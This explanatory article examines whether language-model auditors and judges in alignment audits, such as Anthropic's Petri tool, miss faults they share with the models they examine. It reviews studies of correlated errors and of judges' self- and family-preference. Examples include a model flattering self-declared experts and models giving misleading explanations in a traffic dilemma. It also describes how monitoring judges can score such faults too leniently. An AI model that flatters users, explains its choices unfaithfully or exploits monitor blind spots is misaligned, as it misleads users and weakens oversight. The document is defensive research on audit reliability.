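# Do AI auditors miss the faults they share with the models they audit?

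## How one model audits another, and how shared training could hide a fault

An alignment audit is a search for behaviour that an AI model's developers did not intend, such as lying to users, flattering them, helping with a crime or evading oversight. Developers now use language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, for much of this work. One model, the auditor, invents a situation and talks to the model being tested, the target. Another model, the judge, reads the finished conversation and scores it.

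Researchers use automated judges because they would otherwise have to read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, many of them tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, according to Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced an open-source auditing tool of that name. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It later handed maintenance of the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI laboratory. The models that act as auditor and judge can still come from the same family as the target, and often do. A family is a group of models from one developer that share a name and much of their training, such as Claude, GPT or Qwen.

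If training put the same fault into the auditor and the target, the auditor may miss it. There is little direct evidence on this, because most of the relevant experiments had models grade answers rather than run audits.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose a target model gives ordinary users sound advice but flatters anyone who claims expertise. This is a realistic fault to look for, since Anthropic lists endorsing bad ideas from self-declared experts among the hypotheses a researcher might test with Petri.

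The audit begins when a person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation the auditor should create. For example, it might tell the auditor to play a structural engineer with twenty years' experience who wants to remove a load-bearing wall at home and prop up the floor above with one timber post. Writing seeds is slow. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes brainstorming from real incidents and earlier research, trying rough drafts on a few models, reading the transcripts and revising. People write the seeds because current models, in Anthropic's experience, are poor at inventing scenarios from scratch, though they are good at turning one seed into many variants.

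According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor then writes the target's system message (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message), declares any tools the target may call, and sends the first message as the user. No real software runs behind the tools, so if the target looks up a building code, the auditor makes up the result. The target sees the system message, the user's messages, the tools and their results, but not the seed or the auditor's plan. The auditor and target alternate for up to thirty turns by default.

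The auditor can roll the conversation back at any point and try another line. It keeps a full record of the abandoned branch, which is erased for the target. This is useful in testing for flattery of experts, because that fault is a difference between two replies and one warm reply is little evidence of it. The auditor has to present the same wall and the same post twice, once with the engineer's credentials and once without. The fault would show if, for example, the target told the layperson to stop and call a professional but congratulated the engineer on an elegant solution.

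Next the judge reads the whole transcript, including branches, and gives a score from 1 to 10 on each dimension, with a written justification that cites numbered messages. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 built-in dimensions, including unprompted sycophancy, on which our target might get a 7. The judge also rates the audit itself, including how plausible the scenario looked and whether the auditor ran the audit badly.

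Finally, people sort the transcripts by score and read the worst, which have the highest scores. Anthropic recommends that they also read a representative sample, which would catch some of the judge's mistakes. Without that sample, people are unlikely to open a transcript with a low score, so they usually won't find a fault that the judge missed.

### Where shared training could do harm

Now suppose the auditor and the judge are from the same model family as the target, and the same training taught all three to defer to credentials.

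An auditor that shares a fault with its target may never build the scenario that would reveal it. In the seed about the engineer, a person has already specified the suspected fault. A vaguer seed, such as one for sycophancy in advice on home repairs, leaves the auditor to decide who the user is. An auditor with the same habit of deference as the target has no particular reason to vary the user's credentials or to run the layperson's version for comparison. If it doesn't, the transcript contains no evidence of the fault for any judge to find. Human-written seeds reduce this danger but don't remove it, because the auditor still writes every message that the target receives. Those messages carry the auditor's habits. Anthropic compared a sample of them with logs of human chat and found that they used the word "curious" 233 times as often and had 5.8 times as many questions per message. The comparison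 shows that simulated users come from a narrower range than real ones, but not that the habits differ by model family.

A different failure occurs when flattery appears in the transcript but the judge scores it as acceptable, because its own training taught it to treat deference to a professional as ordinary courtesy. A written rubric ought to prevent this, but Anthropic concedes that what counts as misaligned is inherently subjective and that its judge may miss subtle cases. It also saw judges mark transcripts as misaligned where the rubric explicitly said otherwise. Those judges were too severe, but if a judge's own standard can override the rubric, it could presumably make the judge too lenient as well.

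The judge may instead recognize the flattery as a fault but score it a 4 when it deserves a 7, because the target's prose resembles its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own output, and family preference is its tendency to overrate the output of related models.

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how training can carry such a bias from one model to another. They fine-tuned small base models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those three large models judge the resulting "students" against one another. Their bias score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student. With Mistral-7B as the base model, the score was 23.6% for the pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

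Style explains part of this bias. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in a rerun with a newer Gemini judge; between Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. The judges could not identify their students' answers (their accuracy was 30% to 53%, roughly chance), but a small classifier trained to tell the three students' texts apart was right 82.4% of the time. So a judge can favour its student's answers without being able to identify them, and telling it to ignore answers from related models would probably do little. These results come from judges choosing between two answers, and a judge that scores one long transcript against a rubric may behave differently.

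### Training lineage

A family name is a rough guide to what two models share. Training lineage is a more exact one. It consists of the base model a model was built from, its training data, the teacher models whose output it learned from, and the alignment methods that later shaped its behavior.

Li and colleagues varied the kinship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, with students of GPT-4o and Gemini throughout.

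| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo judging for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging for GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

The comparison rests on one pair of developers, so the exact steps shouldn't be given much weight. But inheritance through synthetic data mattered more than a common brand, and it can occur across brands. Vicuna, an open model outside the GPT family, counts as a student of GPT-4 in the same study. The training method mattered too. Fine-tuning on example answers produced the 23.6%, while direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers marked better and worse, produced 5.2%. The bias also rose with the share of synthetic data in the mix, with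 no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

Outsiders can seldom tell how much training two models share. Most developers do not disclose their training data, few pairs of teacher and student models are publicly known, and it is hard to tell from a finished model how much it learned from another. A researcher who picks an auditor "from a different family" therefore usually knows little more than that the two models have different names.

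### Measuring a shared blind spot

A shared blind spot is a fault in the target that an auditor or judge is more likely to miss because it has the same fault or the same training. That cause is hard to establish. The ideal test would compare the auditor with an equally skilled one whose training is unrelated to the target's, but no such auditor exists.

What researchers can do is assemble faults that they know of independently, either because they trained them in on purpose or because people found them, and count the share that each auditor fails to report. That share is the auditor's miss rate. In a crossed comparison, auditors from each family examine targets from every family. With two families and invented numbers:

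| | Faults missed in A's family | Faults missed in B's family |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor A | 40% | 20% |
| Auditor B | 25% | 30% |

The 40% alone doesn't prove that shared training hid the faults. Auditor A might be a weak auditor, or the faults in A's family might be hard for any auditor to find. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the same difficulty about claims that models have self-knowledge. A model may predict its own output better than another model's because of some general difference between the two models.

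The other three cells deal with both explanations. On faults in A's family, auditor A misses 15 points more than auditor B. On faults in B's family it misses 10 points fewer. Subtracting one gap from the other gives

(40 − 25) − (20 − 30) = 15 + 10 = 25 points.

This works because each miss rate can be written as the sum of the auditor's general weakness, the difficulty of the target's faults, and a penalty if the auditor and target are related. The first subtraction removes the difficulty of A's faults, and the second removes the difficulty of B's. Taking the difference between the two results removes the auditors' general weakness, leaving A's penalty plus B's penalty. The family effect of 25 points therefore averages 12.5 per family, but the four miss rates don't determine how it divides between them.

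The effect would disappear if auditor A missed 40% of the faults in both its own family and B's, and auditor B missed 25% in both. The result would be (40 − 25) − (40 − 25) = 0, because auditor A would be equally worse than auditor B at finding faults in either family.

With only 20 faults in each cell, chance could easily produce the 25-point difference, because its standard error is about 20 points. With 100 faults in each cell, the standard error falls to about 9 points. Both figures treat the faults as independent.

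The method also cannot detect a fault that every family has and every auditor misses equally, because the subtraction cancels it out. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible example. In a traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, killing four men, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the pedestrians, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

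### The case for a related auditor

A family effect can also be negative. This is reasonable to expect, because an auditor that shares the target's training may be best able to predict where the target will go wrong.

The closest evidence comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. In one experiment they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained models to predict whether and how the hint would change a target model's answer, which is similar to predicting whether a claim of expertise would sway it. With Qwen3-8B as the target, a trained copy of Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time, and a trained Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. On a related task, describing the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, the closely related Llama-3-8B matched the target's own score, while Qwen3-8B and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B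 scored lower. However, Qwen3-8B scored only 8.9% on the hint task without the special training, which an off-the-shelf auditor would also lack.

Mayne and colleagues found a smaller advantage in models given no special training. They asked 18 models to explain their answers and measured how much each explanation helped other models predict the explainer's answers to similar questions. A model's own explanation closed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the gap to perfect prediction than an explanation from a model in another family, even when the outside model was stronger. However, they did not test explanations from a model's siblings, which an audit would use. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models predicted other models better the more similar they were, with no extra advantage when predicting themselves. If that holds, a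 sibling auditor would get a good part of the advantage.

Other research is less encouraging. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed on whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models estimate their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their output is) no more accurately than they estimate other models'.

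Even if a related auditor is clearly better at predicting the target's behavior, a related judge may still miss the target's faults. For example, the auditor might be the quickest to guess that twenty years of engineering experience will win the target over, but the judge might then read the result and find nothing wrong with it. Being related would improve the scenario but make the score less reliable, and an overall miss rate would combine the two effects. Petri lets users set the auditor, target and judge separately, so they can measure each effect by giving the same transcripts to judges from different families, then keeping one judge and changing the auditor.

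## How often different models make the same mistakes

Someone who picks an auditor from another developer is relying on it to make different mistakes from the target. Researchers have mostly tested this assumption on exam questions, because an answer key shows which models are wrong and whether they are wrong in the same way. Two teams tested hundreds of models this way in 2025. Both found that models from different developers share far more mistakes than chance would produce, and that the overlap grows as the models get better.

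### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Accurate models agree often even when their errors are unrelated, so agreement alone doesn't show whether they make the same mistakes. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which is 82% agreement. If each were right only 50% of the time, they would agree in this sense on just half the questions.

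In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues, who were comparing image classifiers with people, corrected for this with a measure called error consistency. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept its formula but changed what goes into it. Their measure is CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

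Scores lie between −1 and 1. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as unrelated models of their accuracy would.

Error consistency is based only on whether each model was right, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if they never choose the same wrong option. CAPA counts a match only when both models choose the same option, and it adjusts chance agreement accordingly. If two unrelated models both miss a ten-option question, they have a one-in-nine chance of choosing the same wrong option.

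CAPA also uses the probability that a model gives to each option, not just its top choice. Suppose one model gives 51% to A and 49% to B, and another gives 49% to A and 51% to B. Their probabilities are nearly identical, but comparing only their top choices would count them as disagreeing. CAPA instead defines observed agreement as the probability that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

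Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions, each with options A and B.

| | Question 1 (A is correct) | Question 2 (B is correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A 90%, B 10% | A 80%, B 20% |
| Model 2 | A 70%, B 30% | A 60%, B 40% |

On question 1 the models would match with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and on question 2 with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The average, 0.61, is the observed agreement.

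Chance agreement depends on the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. For model 1 this is (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, and for model 2 it is (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55. Two unrelated models at that level would both be right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. They would both be wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, and with only one wrong option they would then have to match. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505, so

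CAPA = (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

Error consistency would be a perfect 1 here, because both models give A the highest probability on both questions and so get the same questions right. CAPA is much lower because each model splits its probability between answers, and the two would often differ if each answer were drawn at random according to those probabilities.

A high CAPA doesn't prove that two models share training. The formula treats unrelated models' errors as falling on random questions, but a real exam has easy questions and hard ones. Two unrelated models would tend to fail the same hard questions, and CAPA would count that as similarity. It also counts agreement on correct answers, so it measures more than shared error.

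### Judges and teachers that resemble the model

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges overrate models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam in 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in free text. They calculated the similarity scores from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

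Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Across the judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the nine judges and was statistically significant for all of them. The pattern extended to similar models outside the judge's own family, so family preference may be partly a special case of a preference for similar models.

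Even an impartial judge without an answer key has only its own knowledge to go by, so it will accept any wrong answer that it would have given itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect from partiality by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for all the others. The key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also understated the accuracy of models that were better than the one that supplied the key. Instructing a judge to be impartial would not prevent these errors.

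Differences between models were also useful in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model fine-tuned for a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from the labels. Goel and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the large models started at 75.1% accuracy and their small teachers at 79.2%. Training raised the large models to 82.5%. They gained most on tasks where their mistakes differed from their teachers'. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

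The researchers also trained the large models on the correct answers to see what the teachers had contributed. These models got some questions wrong that the teachers got right. On those questions, the large models trained on the teachers' labels were right 42.2% of the time, compared with about 12% on questions that both the teachers and the models trained on correct answers got wrong. So a less accurate model can provide something a stronger one lacks, if their mistakes differ. This is encouraging for using an outside auditor, though teaching a model is a different task from finding its faults.

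These results are all correlations. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that proving similarity is the cause would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, and that this is an open problem.

### Better models, more similar errors

The same team looked at 130 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Average similarity rose with accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, as well as on MMLU-Pro overall. The team also checked whether hard questions were behind the trend. The results partly answer the worry about CAPA and hard questions, because similarity was much the same at every level of difficulty, with a slight rise on the hardest questions.

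The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow users' requests. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers use similar data for this stage. A small comparison within one model family, Falcon3, fits that suspicion. One Falcon3 model is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and another uses a different architecture called Mamba. Before instruction tuning, the two had a CAPA of 0.06 with each other. With Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another company, the transformer had a CAPA of 0.04 and the Mamba model 0.02. After instruction tuning, the transformer's CAPA was higher with Llama (0.17) than with the Mamba model (0.11).

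Kim and colleagues studied what predicts such overlap. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They also used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard that includes proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

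When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some pairs from different companies were much more alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, differing on only about four of some 3,000 shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Anyone who used Palmyra X v3 as an outside auditor of text-unicorn would have been using almost the same model.

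The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement on errors when the others stay fixed. Adding the regression's coefficients gives the following predictions.

| Pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, different companies | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy, same company | 62% | 46% |
| Average accuracy, same company and same base architecture | not available | 54% |
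| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy, different companies | 74% | 45% |

On Helm, two models from the same company agree on their errors only two percentage points more often than two from rival companies. Two accurate models from rival companies agree about 14 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face, a shared company and base architecture together add 14 points, while higher accuracy adds five. The difference probably has at least two causes. Kim and colleagues drew their Hugging Face models from the 500 most accurate on the leaderboard, so the models differed less in accuracy to begin with. Many entries there are also private individuals' adaptations of a large developer's model, so two entries can list different companies but derive from the same model. Their shared origin is then visible in the architecture but not in the company names. Models of similar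 size also agreed more on their errors.

A shared provider therefore predicts shared errors only weakly. An auditor from another company shares, on average, somewhat fewer errors with the target than an equally accurate one from the same company. But an auditor needs to be capable, and capable models share more errors regardless of who makes them. The estimates are also less certain than their small standard errors imply. The Helm regression treats 2,485 pairs as independent observations, although each model appears in 70 of them.

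Some of the overlap may have causes other than shared training. Accurate models mostly miss the trickiest questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose them more often. Mistakes in the answer key would also add to the overlap, because good models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong. The 60% therefore can't be read as a measure of shared training. But if every capable model makes the same mistake, whatever the cause, choosing an auditor from a different supplier won't help.

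The task in Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to what a judge does in an audit. Twenty models read 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description and rated each from 1 to 10 against written criteria. The team rated 450 of the pairings by hand and compared the models' deviations from those ratings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations had a correlation of 0.65. Part of that correlation arises because each deviation subtracts the same human rating, so if the human rated a résumé too harshly, all the models' ratings seem too high. The correlation was 0.02 higher for models from the same company. That difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, though with only 20 models the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

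The team also simulated a job market in which every firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those may have been poor candidates by any standard, but the 20 firms clearly gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

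### Evidence from 2026

The strongest open models in these comparisons, such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, are well behind today's best, so it matters whether later work finds the same thing.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events that had already been decided. Spiro calculated each model's error on a question as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

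The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and always say roughly 50%, each varying independently by about ten points. If half the events happen, their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96. This is because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from both forecasts, and that outcome, which neither forecaster foresaw, makes up nearly all of each error. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that comparison is fair only if both groups faced similar questions and had their errors computed the same way.

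All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro also found that, on questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters' bias varied by topic in much the same way as the models' bias, with a correlation of 0.87. This could mean that models from every developer absorb the same errors from human writing. However, the correlation is based on only five topics, and it disappeared on questions resolved after the launch.

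In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou ignored company names and tried to predict shared errors from the way models write. They had 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6, answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each. They then compared the answers using a file compressor, which shortens text by reusing patterns that appeared earlier in it. Two answers that contain the same patterns compress better together than apart. If one answer compresses to 600 bytes, the other to 500, and the two joined together to 950, the distance between them is (950 − 500) / 600 = 0.75. The distance is lower when the answers have more in common.

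Two texts can also seem close because they use the same characters in similar proportions. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the bytes of every answer, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of the original distance that they couldn't explain by the distance between the scrambled texts. They call this remainder "inferred generative-process diversity", an estimate, based only on the models' answers, of how differently two models produce text.

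They tested this estimate on ten separate benchmarks, where each model answered every question five times. Among pairs of answers with at least one mistake, they counted how often both models gave the same wrong answer. They then calculated how far this exceeded chance, taking into account each model's error rate and how often the other 36 models gave those wrong answers.

Models that wrote more differently shared fewer errors. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held constant, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared errors was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six of them the individual interval included zero. The excess of shared errors fell from 0.167 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike to 0.086 for the pairs that wrote most differently.

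The correlation of −0.216 is real but modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation that remains after the controls. The result also depends on the scrambling step. When distance was left uncorrected and accuracy was held constant, more distant models shared slightly more errors. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether a group of models chosen for their distance catches more mistakes, nor did they compare their measure with company names. They call organisational and architectural labels "weak proxies" for independence, but they base that on the two studies from 2025.

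Newer models from different developers still seem to fail together, since even the most distant pairs shared more errors than the chance calculation predicted. Part of that excess may again come from hard questions, because the calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Neither study from 2026 checks whether the overlap still grows with accuracy, so the evidence for that claim still comes from the older models. Spiro used three models of similar skill, and Tieman and Markou held accuracy constant instead of reporting its effect.

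### From wrong answers to bad conduct

Almost all of these mistakes are wrong answers to questions with known answers. Auditors look for bad conduct, and models that often give the same wrong answers may not behave badly in the same ways.

A model that gets a factual question wrong will usually also fail to spot the same mistake in another model's answer, because both tasks depend on knowing the answer. Faults of conduct may be different, since a model that flatters experts could still recognise flattery in another model's transcript and score it severely. If so, figures such as the 60% on Helm would overstate the risk that auditors miss the faults they share with the models they audit.

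Exam results could also understate the overlap. Exam mistakes often come from gaps in knowledge, whereas a habit such as deferring to credentials probably comes more from later training on what people, or other models, approve of. Two models might have quite different gaps in chemistry but the same habit of deference. The steeper trend among instruction-tuned models is some evidence that later training makes models more alike, but Goel and colleagues measured that trend on exam answers too.

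An exam also supplies the questions, while an auditor has to choose which situations to test. If two auditors both overlook a situation, neither gives a wrong answer to count, so a measure like CAPA would work for auditors only on targets with known faults.

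## Whether judges favour their own model family

Two models can share mistakes without either being partial to the other, so researchers have studied partiality separately. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and they linked this ability to a preference for that writing. They compared the scores a model gave its own answers with the scores it gave other models' answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues point out in *Play Favorites* (2025) that a model that writes better answers would look biased by this measure even if it judged fairly. Much of the later research aims to separate favouritism from differences in answer quality.

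### Same answers, different judges

The clearest way to test whether judges favour their own model family is to keep the answers fixed and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. The study took 194 open-ended prompts from public test sets and paired each family's answer with each of the others, giving six pairs per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 × 6 × 2 × 4). No judge scored its own answers, so any favouritism was toward another model in its family.

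An answer scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, so a judge's support for the four families always averages 50%.

The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other three families' answers an average of 46.0%, a gap of 16.0 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others an average of 50.1%, a gap of −0.4 points. By this measure, the Qwen judge is heavily biased and the Yi judge is fair.

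But the other three judges also gave Qwen's answers more support than Yi's, averaging 54.4% against 42.1%. The Qwen judge's 62.0% support for its own family and the Yi judge's 49.7% for its own were each 7.6 points above those averages, so the two judges were equally biased.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Gap between own family and others, same judge | Gap between own judge and others, same answers |
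|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

(Llama's 3.4 comes from unrounded figures.)

The algebra resembles that of miss rates in a crossed comparison. A judge's support for a family is 50%, plus a term for the general quality of that family's answers, plus a term for that judge's own preference for them. Qwen's 16.0 points are 8.4 from quality plus 7.6 from the judge's preference, and Yi's −0.4 is −8.0 from quality plus the same 7.6. Comparing different judges on the same answers cancels the quality term. Across the four families, the uncorrected gap correlated at 0.95 with ability, as estimated from head-to-head results, so it was almost entirely a measure of ability.

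The corrected gap averaged 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4) and was statistically significant in each family. For scale, Awuni and colleagues note that neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard were typically about one point apart, though that leaderboard measures something different.

One subtraction is enough here only because no judge can favour every model. In an audit, a judge scores each transcript separately and can be lenient or severe with all of them, so an audit needs a full crossed comparison, which uses two subtractions.

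Related judges gave an average of 55.1%, which is 5.1 points above an even split, while outside judges gave 48.3%, or 1.7 points below it. Outside judges would be expected to fall below an even split if they favoured their own families whenever those were the opponents. About a quarter of the 6.7-point gap therefore seems to come from this favouritism, so outside judges aren't a neutral baseline.

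Quality could still explain the gap if related judges were better at spotting merits that unrelated judges overlook. The researchers tested this by having people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. They dropped one of the three annotators under criteria fixed in advance, and the remaining two agreed on 266 pairs. On the pairs the team could match to all four judges, a family tie raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45%. If quality were the cause, adding the human verdict to the regression should have shrunk that figure, but it rose slightly, to 47%. The check is only moderately strong, because the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs. The judges also matched the human consensus only 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common verdict.

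The judges also favoured whichever answer came first. They picked it 77.8% of the time, and swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of cases. Random variation alone can't produce a rate that high, because a judge that picks its preferred answer with probability p each time will pick different winners in the two orders with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma picked different winners on 78.8% of pairs, about what one would expect from a judge that ignored the content and took the first answer 88% of the time.

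Averaging the two orders stops this habit from creating a false family preference, but it also hides real ones, because a contradictory pair counts as a draw. On pairs where the judge made the same choice in both orders, the family gap was 21.1 points. Consistent judges such as Qwen supply more of those pairs than Gemma does, so this isn't a better estimate. The gap ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points across 72 variations of the analysis, so the evidence that it exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size, at least for these four families. Removing Qwen from the judges reduced the gap to 3.7 points.

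### Families without the preference

Other designs give less uniform results. Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answer 596 prompts, then had the same nine score all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers used the human scores to predict each judge's scores, allowing for how strict the judge was and how closely it followed human opinion. They counted anything above the predicted score as self-preference if the answer was the judge's own, and as family preference if it came from another model in the judge's family. In their invented example, people rate two answers at 0.5, but a judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to a rival's, so its self-preference is 0.25.

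Spiliopoulou and colleagues found family preference in the GPT and Claude judges but none in the Llama and Mistral judges. Self-preference also varied within families. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models favoured their own answers, two older Claude models barely did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, most of all on faithfulness to the source text. The effects were small in absolute terms, but average scores all fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and the bias was about as large as the 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

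Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used other models instead of people as the reference. Their DBG score, named for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" one, is the share of comparisons a judge awarded to itself minus the share it was awarded by a panel of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct competed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the Qwen judge gave itself 52.3% of the wins, the Llama judge gave Qwen 50.0%, and the panel gave Qwen 54.5%. Compared with the panel, the Qwen judge rated itself 2.2 points too low and the Llama judge rated Qwen 4.5 points too low. Without the panel, Qwen would have appeared to favour itself, and there would have been no way to tell which judge was partial.

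A preference shared by all three panel members would be mistaken for quality. The panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on 100 pairs.

Chen and colleagues also report that larger models are less biased, with a DBG score of 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1% for the 14B version. Part of this difference is probably due to the smaller model's incompetence as a judge. A judge that chose at random would give itself 50% of the wins, and a very small model presumably deserves hardly any against a 70B opponent, so random choice alone would produce a very high score. The other studies don't support a simple rule about size. Awuni and colleagues found a smaller family gap with small judges (4.6 points) than with large ones, and in *Play Favorites* the strongest Claude model favoured itself more than the weaker Claude models favoured themselves.

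### Familiar text

A judge that hasn't been told who wrote an answer may still favour one from its own model family because it finds the text more predictable. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can measure how well it would have predicted a given text. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges gave the average token a probability of about 50% when the answer came from a model in their own family and about 25% when it came from another family.

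Predictable answers also won more often. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the coefficient for a family tie by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The corresponding advantage in the odds of winning fell from about 35% to about 12%, but remained statistically significant. A general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict which answers won.

The 61% can't be taken as the share of the bias that familiarity causes, because coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when a variable is added even if it explains none of the family effect. A common cause could also make text from a model in the same family both easier to predict and better liked. For example, a model trained to favour cautious answers will tend to write them, find them predictable and rate them highly. Awuni and colleagues say a proper test, which they haven't run, would vary predictability while holding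 quality fixed.

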